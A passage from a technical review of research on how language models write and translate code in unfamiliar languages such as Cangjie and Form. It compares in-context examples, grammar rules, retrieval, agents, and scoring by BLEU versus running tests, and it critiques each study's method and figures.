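The researchers recorded whether each translation failed to compile, crashed, ran but gave a wrong output, or was correct. With 5 to 25 examples, compile errors became less common, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached its highest share of correct translations. With 125 and 625 examples, correct translations became rarer, while crashes and wrong outputs became more common.

The compile rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by 5.4 points as the number of examples rose from 25 to 625. Programs that compile either crash, give a wrong output or are correct, so if crashes and wrong outputs increased over the same range, correct translations must have fallen by more than 5.4 points. That would be a large drop, because only about 17% of the translations in the twelve published pairs were correct.

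Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues suggest that a model has a limited "attention budget", so hundreds of examples distract it from the program it has to translate. They also suspect that the model starts to imitate surface features of the examples, though their evidence for this is mixed. They used BLEU to measure how much wording the translations shared with reference solutions. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, this similarity kept rising up to 625 examples even though fewer programs compiled, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it peaked at 125.

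The experiment isolates the effect of the number of examples but provides little evidence about the effect of their quality. Most of 625 random programs will be unrelated to the one the model must translate. The researchers expect well-chosen examples to reduce the decline, but left testing this for future work.

### Choosing the examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, tested whether similar problems make good examples, using four models on two kinds of task. The first was 362 LeetCode contest problems, in Python and Java. For each, a search program added the five most similar solved problems to the prompt. The second was 1,427 functions missing from real Python projects, taken from the DevEval benchmark. Here the search added five pieces of code from the same project. The table gives pass@1 for one of their search methods,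 which compares texts by meaning instead of shared words.

| Model | LeetCode, Python: no examples | LeetCode, Python: similar problems | LeetCode, Java: no examples | LeetCode, Java: similar problems | DevEval: no examples | DevEval: code from the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.8% | 40.9% | 41.7% | 38.7% | 14.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.4% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 24.7% |
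| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.2% | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite | 30.9% | 26.8% | 34.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 23.4% |

Showing similar solved problems lowered the LeetCode score in seven of the eight comparisons. Other ways of searching for examples, including one that matched problems by the algorithm they need, did not improve on the plain prompt either. The models seem to have made little use of the examples, because their programs were no closer to the examples than programs they wrote without them. These models already write Python and Java fluently, and LeetCode supplies the form of the answer, so a solution to another problem would help only if the model could take a method from it.

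Adding code from the same project to the prompt more than doubled some of the DevEval scores, because it contained details the model could not have guessed, such as the names of the project's own functions. But part of this gain came from tests of the function that the model had to write, which the meaning-based searches found for over half of the tasks. In one case, a Qwen model left out the prefix of a text label it had to build, but got the label right when the prompt included a retrieved test that contained it.

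A simpler search by shared words found only about 2% of the tests, yet it raised the score of Qwen2.5 32B from 15.2% to 26.7%. This gain of 11.5 points, made almost without the tests, is about half of the gain in the table. Adding the location of each piece of code within the project raised this model's score by another three or four points.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested which parts of an example matter by putting the correct LeetCode solution in the prompt and altering it in different ways. With the intact solution, Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.5% in Python. Its score fell to 63.0% when they renamed the variables `var0`, `var1` and so on, and to 55.5% when they renamed the functions too. Qwen2.5 32B's score fell much less, from 98.6% to 93.1% and 89.2%. Common but misleading names lowered scores more than numbered ones. These tests mostly measure whether a model can recognize and copy an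 answer in its prompt. On DevEval, where the examples were not the answer, renaming the variables lowered GPT-4o mini's score by six points.

Their figures only partly support their conclusion that models depend more on an example's formatting in Java than in Python. Breaking the example up into a bare list of tokens lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 15 points in Python and 11 in Java, and Qwen2.5 32B's by 12 and 4. GPT-4o mini's losses in the two languages were almost equal. Replacing the language's keywords and symbols with English phrases lowered scores more in Java than in Python for three of the four models, most of all for Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 28 points in Java and 14 in Python.

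The choice of sample results matters too. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?*, added single sample results to HumanEval prompts and measured how improbable the correct program was under the model. Code Llama 7B scored 3.21 with no sample result, 3.15 with the median one and 1.76 with the best one (lower is better). Adding more random sample results helped up to about six and then made little difference. Finding the best sample result this way requires the correct program, so they built two methods to predict it. One picks the sample results that are hardest for the model to predict, and both improved Code Llama's scores.

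Examples also interact. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites earlier research, mostly outside programming, in which the order of the examples changed a model's answers. Other work it cites suggests that a set's value depends on what its examples cover together. If this holds for code, five Gleam functions that all filter a list, even if each resembles the task, would be less useful than five that use different parts of the language.

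### Why the studies disagree

*UniPar* (Bitan, Kadosh and colleagues, 2025) found almost no benefit from examples. It tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B on translating scientific programs between ordinary code, OpenMP (annotations that spread work across processors) and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips). One or two examples hardly changed the compile rate, and three lowered it noticeably. Llama made small syntax errors even when the example was similar or identical to the program it had to translate.

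The length of the examples could be one reason. Each was a whole program with its translation, and the source files had up to 7,500 tokens, so three examples could add as many as 45,000 tokens. Bitan and colleagues suspect that this much text dilutes the model's attention, and that examples convey the overall structure of an answer better than its details. Their test set had only 76 translations, so they could easily have missed an effect of five points in either direction.

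A very small model gains little from a solved example because it cannot apply it, as with DeepSeek Coder 1B in R, and a strong model may not need one. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of strong recent models on mathematics problems and served mainly to align the format of their answers, while weaker models could still benefit. In programming, *CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested examples that included an explanation of the solution. It highlights a 5.72% gain in code generation for DeepSeek-V3, while other kinds of added context improved code review by up to 33%. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so they probably gain even less in familiar languages.

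How well the model already handles the language seems to matter more. The LeetCode experiments used Python and Java, and showing similar problems did not help. In R, which the larger models could write but whose conventions they often missed, two examples raised scores by up to eight points. On single functions, instruction-following models gained the most in MoonBit, which barely appeared in their training data.

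Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues picked their examples at random, while Giagnorio and colleagues searched for the five functions closest to each task. When the model doesn't know the language well, a function that resembles the task is more likely than a random program to use the notation the answer needs. When the model does know the language, the search helps little, as the LeetCode results show. No study here compared random and similar examples in a language that was new to the model, so it is unclear how much of the MoonBit gain came from the search.

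Finally, Tao and colleagues counted correct outputs, while Bitan and colleagues judged the effect of examples only by the compile rate. When Bitan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 898 translations, its compile rate rose only modestly, but its share of correct programs more than doubled. If examples in the prompt had a similar effect, most of it would not have shown up in the compile rate.

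## Grammar rules, documentation or code in the prompt

A model given solved examples has to infer the rules of an unfamiliar language. A prompt can also state the rules directly, or include pages of the manual or code from public projects. Cheng and colleagues compared these kinds of help on the same tasks in Cangjie, Huawei's language for HarmonyOS apps, and also ran models as agents that could look things up themselves.

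### Five ways to ask for Cangjie

Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval and ask for a single function. The other 84 come from ClassEval, a Python benchmark in which the model writes a whole class. The researchers left out ClassEval's remaining 16 tasks because they rely on Python libraries such as `sqlite3`. One researcher translated the tasks, solutions and tests by hand, and two others with Cangjie experience reviewed every task. The researchers also checked that the tests rejected deliberately broken solutions.

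They chose six large models, because smaller ones had scored close to zero in trial runs. Each model wrote one program per task under these conditions:

- No help: the prompt contains only the task, with its signature in Cangjie.
- Documentation: the model lists keywords it might need, and a search program adds the three best matches from the official manual and library reference.
- Code: the search program adds three pieces of Cangjie from a collection of about 62,000 functions and classes in public projects.
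- Grammar rules: a 2,146-token summary of the language goes in front of the task.
- Agent: the model works in a command-line coding tool, where it can read the manual, run the compiler and revise its program over many steps. Only three of the models ran this way.

The grammar summary covers 20 topics, from variables and strings to reserved keywords. On many of them a Python habit leads to an error:

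| Topic | Python | Cangjie |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | `if x > 0:` | `if (x > 0) {` |
| Loops | `for i in range(n):` | `for (i in 0..n) {` |
| Variables | `count = 1` | `var count = 1` |
| Values that may be missing | `Optional[int]` | `?Int64` |
| Short unnamed functions | `lambda i: values[i]` | `{ i => values[i] }` |

With these rules, the averaging function from the first section becomes:

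```
func mean_positive(numbers: Array<Int64>): ?Float64 {
    var total = 0
    var count = 0
    for (n in numbers) {
        if (n > 0) {
            total += n
            count += 1
        }
    }
    if (count == 0) {
        return None
    }
    return Some(Float64(total) / Float64(count))
}
```

Much of Cangjie's syntax resembles Swift or Rust, so a model that knows those languages can write Cangjie code that is almost correct. For example, some models wrote anonymous functions in Rust's notation, `|acc, x|`, which the Cangjie compiler rejects.

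### Scores with each kind of help

The table gives pass@1 over all 248 tasks.

| Model | No help | Documentation | Code | Grammar rules | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% | 50.4% | 66.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.3% | 23.8% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2.8% | 14.1% | 16.5% | 33.9% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0% | 20.2% | 10.9% | 30.2% | – |
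| ERNIE-4.5 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 24.6% | – |

The grammar rules raised the scores of all six models by 22 to 46 points, and each model scored higher with them than with either kind of retrieval. GPT-5 scored even higher as an agent, but Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder scored lower as agents than with the rules alone. As an agent, Qwen3-Coder scored 21.4% in the tool iFlow and 19.0% in a second tool, Qwen Code.

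Neither kind of retrieval was clearly better. Code helped four models more and documentation helped two more, with averages of 17.4% for code and 16.8% for documentation. In *RAR*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues retrieved both solved examples and documentation for Excel formulas and two other low-resource languages, which beat retrieving either alone by 2.81% to 26.14%.

Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why retrieval did poorly in Cangjie. The search matched words, but task descriptions share few words with source code. The collection was also small, so many library functions appeared in it once or never. For a task about the prefixes of a string, the search returned documentation on lists, and the model called `substring`, a function that Cangjie doesn't have. For another task, it returned valid but irrelevant code, and the model wrote `while i < n` without the parentheses that Cangjie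 requires.

They also argue that retrieved examples cannot fix syntax the model has not seen. That is hard to reconcile with the large gains from five retrieved functions in MoonBit. Those functions came with descriptions, so each showed a task and its solution, while the Cangjie prompts had three pieces of project code. The published grammar prompt also instructs the model to follow the rules strictly and add missing imports, while the retrieval prompts only add the retrieved text. Those instructions could account for some of the advantage of the grammar rules.

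### Where the programs fail

With no help, compile rate and pass@1 differed by at most about three points for every model. Of the 13 GPT-5 programs that compiled, 12 passed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the algorithms but cannot yet write programs that compile.

Thirteen programs are weak evidence for that, since the few that compiled were probably the simplest. The scores with grammar rules are better evidence. On the HumanEval tasks, 110 of GPT-5's 164 programs compiled with the rules in the prompt, and 105 of those passed, so the logic was nearly always right when the Cangjie was valid. On the ClassEval tasks, only 34 of 84 programs compiled and 20 passed, so writing whole classes caused problems beyond the grammar.

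The researchers also sorted the failures by cause. They labeled 788 of GPT-5's failed programs by hand, then had a language model label the rest, with a second model as a check. The two models agreed on about 99% of the labels. The table converts the published shares into numbers of programs, out of 1,488 for each kind of prompt (six models on 248 tasks each).

| Outcome | No help | Documentation | Code | Grammar rules |
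|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax from another language | 1,186 | 754 | 696 | 283 |
| Missing or misused library function | 175 | 327 | 399 | 327 |
| Wrong type, or change to a fixed value | 37 | 57 | 101 | 154 |
| Logic error | 8 | 38 | 25 | 87 |
| Other failure | 8 | 62 | 8 | 93 |
| Passed | 74 | 250 | 259 | 544 |

The grammar rules removed about three-quarters of the foreign syntax, and retrieval removed about 40%. Library errors became more common with every kind of help, probably because each program has only one label. A program with foreign syntax could also have called functions that don't exist, and the second mistake became visible only when the first was gone. Most of the "other" failures with grammar rules were programs that defined their own `main` function, which clashed with the one in the test set-up, so these failures are weak evidence of how well the model writes Cangjie.

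### An earlier attempt with formal grammars

The success of the grammar rules contrasts with a result in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), which tested Codex on small special-purpose languages, such as one for calendar commands. In early trials, putting a language's full formal grammar before the solved examples brought no improvement.

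They then gave each example its own short grammar, with only the rules its answer uses. For a request to find Wednesday's meeting with Bob, it might be:

```
event      ::= "QueryEvent(" constraint ")"
constraint ::= "(&" constraint constraint ")"
             | "(start_?" date ")"
             | "(attendee_?" attendee ")"
date       ::= "Wednesday"
attendee   ::= "Bob"
```

Each rule lists what the name on its left can stand for, with a vertical bar between alternatives. A program can extract these rules by parsing the answer. For a new request, the model first predicts the short grammar needed and then writes a command that follows it.

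This method, combined with a check that kept the output grammatical, raised the share of correct answers from 81.5% to 88.9% on questions about US geography and from 46.4% to 52.4% on calendar commands. When the researchers supplied the correct short grammar, the scores reached 96.8% and 83.6%. Many of the remaining errors therefore came from choosing the wrong rules.

One of their baselines suggests why the full grammar did not help. When they forced Codex to produce only text that the full grammar allows, the scores rose by less than three points. Codex evidently made few grammatical mistakes after seeing 16 or 32 solved examples, so a list of all the rules could correct little. In Cangjie, by contrast, about 80% of the programs contained syntax from other languages when the prompt had no examples.

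### The cost in tokens

Qwen3-Coder used about 1,000 tokens per Cangjie task with no help, 3,300 with the grammar rules and between 1,700 and 4,600 with retrieval. As an agent, it used about 35,000 tokens per task in iFlow and more than 220,000 in Qwen Code. Nearly all of the agent's tokens were input, because an agent processes the manual pages and its own earlier steps again at each turn. Providers often charge less for repeated input, so prices probably differ less than token counts.

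GPT-5's agent was the only one that outperformed a single prompt with the grammar rules. It gained 16.5 points but used about 392,000 tokens per HumanEval task and 618,000 per ClassEval task, roughly 80 times as many as the single prompt.

Cheng and colleagues suggest using the tokens for repeated attempts instead. When GPT-5 wrote ten programs per task with the grammar rules, at least one passed in 96.3% of HumanEval tasks and 42.9% of ClassEval tasks. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 84.8% and 32.1%, at about eight times the cost.

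This comparison favors repeated attempts, since they get ten chances and the agent gets one. For short functions, a programmer could find most of the working programs by compiling them all, since nearly every HumanEval program that compiled also passed its tests. Many classes that compile still fail, so the programmer would need tests to find the working ones.

### An agent built for learning a language

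*Bridging the Knowledge Void* describes an agent designed for unfamiliar languages and also tests it on Cangjie. The agent can list the contents of the documentation, open a section, search by meaning and look up a type. It can also run any code and submit a program to public tests. It stops when a program passes these tests or after 15 turns, and hidden tests then determine the score.

In one successful run, the agent used the tools together to write a program that splits a text and converts its parts to numbers. It searched for how to do both, then tried to open a manual page at an address that didn't exist. It then listed the documentation's structure, found the right page and tested the conversion on its own. Its first complete function mishandled a value that could be missing, and a later version failed because of a missing import. After one more search, the program passed on the twelfth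 turn.

The table gives pass@1 on the 155 HumanEval tasks in this study's version of the benchmark.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| Documentation, one round of searches | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Documentation, up to five rounds | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Agent | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

One round of searches raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max by 37 to 39 points, far more than most models gained from documentation in CangjieBench. The search matched passages to queries by meaning, and a model could submit five queries and receive five passages for each. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and versions of Cangjie, but it suggests that the weak retrieval results in CangjieBench reflect the search method as much as the documentation.

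Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.2% of the tasks with no help, so some models had learned a fair amount of Cangjie by late 2025. A language's age is not enough to tell how much of it a particular model knows.

The researchers removed the tools one at a time with Qwen3-Max. Without the search by meaning, the agent's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, often because it ran out of turns. The score fell to the same level when the agent could not run or submit code. Five rounds of searches without an agent scored about the same, so the tools for browsing the manual added almost nothing unless the model could also check its code. Some of the agent's lead over the search methods also comes from the public tests, which those methods did not have.

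The agent also beat two models trained specifically on Cangjie, and the authors conclude that learning during the task works better than fine-tuning. But the trained models had about seven billion weights each, so the difference could be partly due to model size. When Giagnorio and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model, further training worked better than putting a manual in the prompt.

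*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compares retrieval, agents, tool calling and generation guided by feedback. It reports that tool calling helped more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while high-resource languages benefited more from agents and retrieval. The Cangjie results fit the first finding better than the second, since agents and retrieval also brought large gains in that low-resource language. The distinction between agents and tool calling is not sharp, because agents work by calling tools.

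### A short guide to Form

Cangjie is a new general-purpose language. Form dates from 1984 but has a narrow use in particle physics, where it simplifies very large algebraic expressions. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, tested open-weight models on Form with and without the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide.

Without the guide, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 open-ended instructions. The four models also tested without it on 44 tutorial exercises failed every time. The table shows the results with the guide in the prompt. "Ran" means that Form executed the program without an error, and "correct" means that the output matched the reference, counting only tasks where a comparison was possible.

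| Model | 664 fully specified tasks: correct | 100 instructions: ran | 100 instructions: correct | 44 exercises: ran | 44 exercises: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8% | 65.0% | 5.6% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5% | 55.0% | 5.6% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3% | 48.0% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6% | 39.0% | 3.4% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

Unlike the HumanEval programs in Cangjie, most Form programs that ran were wrong on the last two sets. Many of the 100 instructions leave the exact result open, so a reasonable program could fail the comparison. The exercises are fully specified, yet GLM-5.3 ran 24 and got only eight right. A short Form program shows how this can happen:

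```
Symbols y;
Local F = 0;
#do k = 1, 3
  Local F = F + y^`k';
#enddo
Print;
.end
```

A Python programmer would expect y + y² + y³, but Form prints only y³ because each `Local` line replaces the previous one unless a `.sort` command comes between them. Compilers don't report this kind of mistake, so a model needs the rule to avoid it.

The zero scores without the guide are hard to interpret. On a third set of 32 multi-step tasks, also without the guide, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved seven, eight and nine, respectively, of the 22 tasks with a checkable answer. Chargeishvili attributes the contrast to these tasks being self-contained and closer to ordinary symbolic programming. It is still odd that models able to solve them wrote no valid program in a hundred attempts at easier ones. The sample instructions in the paper do not name Form. If nothing else in the prompt did,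 the models may have answered in another language.

Chargeishvili also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 4,633 examples, most of them Form programs that had run successfully. Without the guide, the trained model solved 97.7% of the fully specified tasks and the untrained model solved none. With the guide, 34% of the untrained model's programs for the 100 instructions ran. This is good evidence that training helps, but it is a weak test of documentation. The guide stopped after 6,000 characters, although these models could have read a much longer one, and none of them could run Form and correct their own errors. The training data also came from the same kind of process as the 100 instructions, so the trained model may have learned some of their conventions.

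### When the Python source gets in the way

Cheng and colleagues also ran each Cangjie task as a translation, adding a working Python solution to the description. This should make the task easier, but with the grammar rules GPT-5's score fell from 50.4% to 37.9%. The number of programs shows where it lost ground:

| GPT-5 with grammar rules | Description only | Description and Python source |
|---|---|---|
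| HumanEval: compiled | 110 of 164 | 74 of 164 |
| HumanEval: passed | 105 of 164 | 73 of 164 |
| ClassEval: compiled | 34 of 84 | 26 of 84 |
| ClassEval: passed | 20 of 84 | 21 of 84 |

The researchers think the source pulls the model towards Python habits that the compiler rejects. The fall in compiled programs fits this explanation, but the errors suggest that the habits mostly involved library functions, not grammar. Across all six models, adding the Python source slightly reduced the number of programs with foreign syntax, from 283 to about 270, but increased the number that misused the library from 327 to about 420. The models apparently tend to copy Python function calls into Cangjie, and the grammar rules do not list the library.

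The effect is also less general than GPT-5's result suggests. Qwen3-235B lost six points, but the other four models' scores rose or fell by less than three. With no grammar rules in the prompt, adding the Python source left one model's score unchanged and raised the others by at most 2.4 points.

Java source code did not cause this harm in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*. Qwen3-Max scored 46.5% on the HumanEval tasks with one round of documentation searches, and 48.4% when translating Java solutions to HumanEval problems under the same conditions. Copying from Java may be less risky because Java, like Cangjie, puts conditions in parentheses and blocks in braces. But the GPT-5 result also involved a different model and a different kind of help, and neither study compared Python and Java sources directly.

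As an agent, GPT-5 solved 191 of the 248 tasks with the Python source instead of 166. Nearly all of the gain came from ClassEval, where it solved 49 tasks instead of 27, although about the same number of programs compiled. The Python source specifies what each method has to do, which helps a model that can already write Cangjie that compiles.

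## Translating code from one language to another

A working program specifies a task more exactly than a description in words, which is why a Python source helped GPT-5's agent write whole classes in Cangjie. It also makes the translation easier to check, because a tester can run both programs on any input and compare the outputs. Yet some translation studies never run the code, and one of them is a main source for the claim that translating into strictly typed languages is harder than translating into Python.

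### Likeness to a reference

BLEU is a score from research on translation between human languages. It compares the tokens of a translation with those of a reference solution. For runs of one, two, three and four tokens, it takes the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄) and combines the four shares:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B penalizes translations that are shorter than the reference. If the translation has c tokens and the reference has r, B is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. CodeBLEU, a variant for code, also compares the programs' syntax and how values pass between variables.

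A translation can also be evaluated by running it. Computational accuracy is the share of translations that give the same outputs as the original program on a set of test inputs. With one attempt per program, it is the same as pass@1.

The two kinds of score can disagree. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a C++ function that returns the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in binary. When n is 4, 5, 6 or 7, the function returns 7, which is 111 in binary.

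```cpp
int smallestNumber(int n) {
    int b = log2(n) + 1;
    return (1 << b) - 1;
}
```

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B translated the signature and the last line into Rust correctly, but it computed `b` like this:

```rust
let b = (n as f64).log2().ceil() as i32;
```

C++ drops the fraction when it stores the result in `b`, so `b` is 3 for every n from 4 to 7. The Rust version rounds the logarithm up and does not add 1. This gives the right answer for 5, 6 and 7 but fails for every power of two. For 4, it sets `b` to 2 and returns 3.

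Suppose the reference solution uses `.floor() as i32 + 1` where the wrong function uses `.ceil() as i32`. If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the wrong function shares 37 of its 38 tokens and 28 of its 35 four-token sequences with the reference, and its BLEU score is 84. When given pseudocode, the same model wrote a correct function that computes `b` with `let b = 32 - n.leading_zeros();`. That function scores only 53 against the same reference.

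CodeBLEU also does not work equally well for every language. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering five languages, had to leave Rust out of the analyses that rely on CodeBLEU.

### Prompt wording and direction, scored by likeness

Aljagthami, Banabila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Translation*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 translate 24 functions among C++, Java, Python and C#. They compared a one-sentence prompt asking for the translation with a detailed prompt listing ten requirements, such as keeping variable names, comments and control flow. They also compared instructions in English and Arabic. They evaluated the translations with both similarity scores but ran no tests.

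They report that the detailed prompt gave better translations and that English prompts scored 13 to 15% higher than Arabic ones. They also report that translating into languages with stricter type systems, such as C# and C++, is typically harder than translating into Python. Jiang and colleagues repeat the claim about type systems in their survey, citing this study.

All three findings are weaker because they rely on overlap with reference code. A prompt that asks for the same variable names and comments will raise that overlap even if the code works no better. Arabic instructions could lower it without harming the code, for example if a model wrote its comments in Arabic. When Afrin and colleagues ran programs that models had written from prompts in five human languages, English had no consistent advantage.

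The study's BLEU scores show how little the measure can indicate about translation quality. The first row gives the score for the untranslated source program.

| | Java to C# | C++ to Java | Python to Java | Java to Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source left unchanged | 77.2 | 66.6 | 34.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

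Unchanged source code scored higher than GPT-4o's translations in ten of the twelve translation directions. The comparison is rough because the scores for unchanged code seem to come from an earlier paper and probably cover more functions. Still, Java and C# look so alike that unchanged Java code scores 77 when evaluated as a C# translation.

DeepSeek-V3's scores are also suspicious because its translations into Java scored exactly 96.69 whether the source was Python, C++ or C#. This is unlikely to be chance, so either the model reproduced published solutions from memory or the table contains an error.

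The direction of translation that scored higher also depended on the measure. Most models, given the detailed prompt, scored higher on CodeBLEU from Python to Java than from Java to Python, although Java is the strictly typed language of the two. Three of the four models scored higher on BLEU from Java to Python.

### Running the translations in both directions

Tao and colleagues used Code Llama 13B to translate their HumanEval solutions between all pairs of 14 languages. On average, 86% of translations into Python worked, but only 67% of those out of Python did. Rust was the hardest target language, at 59%.

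The four untyped targets (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and PHP) averaged 78%, and the ten strictly typed ones averaged 70%. Without Python, the gap shrinks to less than six points. The typed languages range from 59% in Rust to 79% in TypeScript. Contamination may also have raised the Python score, since HumanEval's original solutions are in Python.

A model can also translate from a language much more accurately than into it. StarCoderBase, whose main training data did not include Swift, got 80% of its translations from Swift to Python right but only 34% of those from Python to Swift.

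Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, tested eight open models that run on local hardware. The models translated programs in Go, Java and Python into each other and into C# and Rust, for a total of twelve language pairs. Most programs came from two collections of contest solutions, CodeNet and AVATAR, and 14 were hand-written tasks on bit operations. The study used four prompt designs and produced 67,071 translations.

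Codestral, a code model from Mistral, did best, with 56.3% right. The next best model got 27.5%. The table pools Codestral's published results by target language.

| Target | Correct | Did not compile | Crashed or timed out | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 77.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Python | 60.7% | 0.2% | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| C# | 57.7% | 6.5% | 28.8% | 7.1% |
| Rust | 51.9% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 7.1% |
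| Go | 41.6% | 34.2% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Java, a strictly typed language, was the easiest target, and Python scored 16 points lower. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that Java's compiler acts as a filter, so programs that compile are likely to be correct. This can't explain the gap, because a compiler rejects programs without repairing them. Crashes seem to be the cause instead, since the table shows that nearly a third of the Python programs crashed or timed out.

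Kowalczuk and colleagues name input parsing as a frequent cause of the Python crashes. Java and Go programs often read one number at a time and ignore line breaks:

```java
int a = scanner.nextInt();
int b = scanner.nextInt();
```

A literal translation into Python reads one line for each number, and it crashes if both numbers are on the same line:

```python
a = int(input())
b = int(input())
```

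The published error rates fit this explanation. Programs in Python, C# and Rust usually read whole lines. When Codestral translated from Java or Go into these three languages, 27 to 45% of the programs crashed or timed out. When it translated from Python, 8% of the C# programs and 13% of the Rust programs did. Part of the effect of translation direction in this study may therefore come from how contest programs read input, and that part might not appear in other kinds of code.

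Which translation direction a model does better in can depend on the test set. On CodeNet, Codestral got 87% right from Python to Java and 54% from Java to Python. On AVATAR, it got 61% right from Python to Java and 67% from Java to Python.

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a different view of translation direction in *TRACE*. They tested 28 models on translation among C++, Java and Python and, while building their benchmark, counted the tasks that no model solved.

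| Direction | Tasks | Solved by no model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 423 | 14 | 3% |
| Java to C++ | 409 | 20 | 5% |
| Java to Python | 401 | 29 | 7% |
| C++ to Python | 401 | 32 | 8% |
| Python to Java | 423 | 35 | 8% |
| Python to C++ | 409 | 87 | 21% |

Translation between the two strictly typed languages left the fewest tasks unsolved. Translation from Python to C++ left the most, which suggests that missing types in the source matter more than strict types in the target. A translator working from Python to C++ has to infer whether a function's input is an array or a single number, and whether a total fits in 32 bits, because the Python code does not declare either.

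Tao and colleagues added the function's signature in the target language to the prompt. This raised the score for translating Python to C++ from 60% to 68%, the largest gain among 13 target languages. On average, signatures added 3.7 points for translation into Python and 3.5 points for translation from Python, so they do more than supply types missing from the source code.

Strict typing thus has some effect on how hard translation is, but the pair of languages matters more. Rust and Go are hard to translate into for both the HumanEval and the contest programs, while Java and C# are often easy.

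### Finding the code in the reply

Models often surround their code with explanations, even when the prompt forbids it. A script has to extract the program before a tester can run it. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on the same replies:

- Remove only the Markdown fences, the lines of backticks that mark the beginning and end of code.
- Remove the fences and any text that begins with a known phrase, such as an introduction to the code.
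- Assume that the reply follows the requested format and take what is inside the fences.
- Give every line points for signs of code, such as brackets and keywords, and subtract points for signs of ordinary text, such as bullet points. The script then uses these scores to find the program and repairs missing fences.

They call the last method Flexible Extraction. The table gives the share of translations that passed the tests with each method.

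| Model | Fences only | Fences and known phrases | Fixed format | Flexible Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral | 15.6% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| Average of all eight models | 13.9% | 19.8% | 13.6% | 21.2% |

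The method used to extract code from a model's output can change which model scores best. With only the code fences removed, Codestral scores slightly below Dolphin-Mixtral, but with Flexible Extraction it scores twice as high. Llama 3 scores zero if the script expects a fixed format.

Kowalczuk and colleagues report that their method, Flexible Extraction, raised measured accuracy by about 53% in relative terms, from 13.9% to 21.2%. That is a gain of 7.3 percentage points over the crudest extraction method, and more than half of it comes from Codestral alone. Flexible Extraction scores only 1.4 points higher than removing fences and known phrases. More importantly for comparing studies, two teams with identical translations could publish very different scores if they extracted the code differently.

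### Prompt wording and a round of repair

Two of the models, both with about seven billion weights, were tested with all four prompt designs. The table shows the share of correct translations on the contest programs.

| Prompt | Dolphin-Mistral | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and a one-line request | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Adds a role ("skilled software developer") and asks for code only | 21.7% | 7.6% |
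| Also shows how to mark the code in Markdown | 22.7% | 8.5% |
| Describe the program in words, then write it from the description | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Kowalczuk and colleagues call the third design one-shot, but its example is a placeholder that shows only the answer format, so the prompt is still zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definition. The third design's small advantage over the second may come as much from code that is easier to extract as from better code. For Dolphin-Phi-2, the smallest of the four models tested with both designs, the extra instructions lowered the score from 6.1% to 3.8%.

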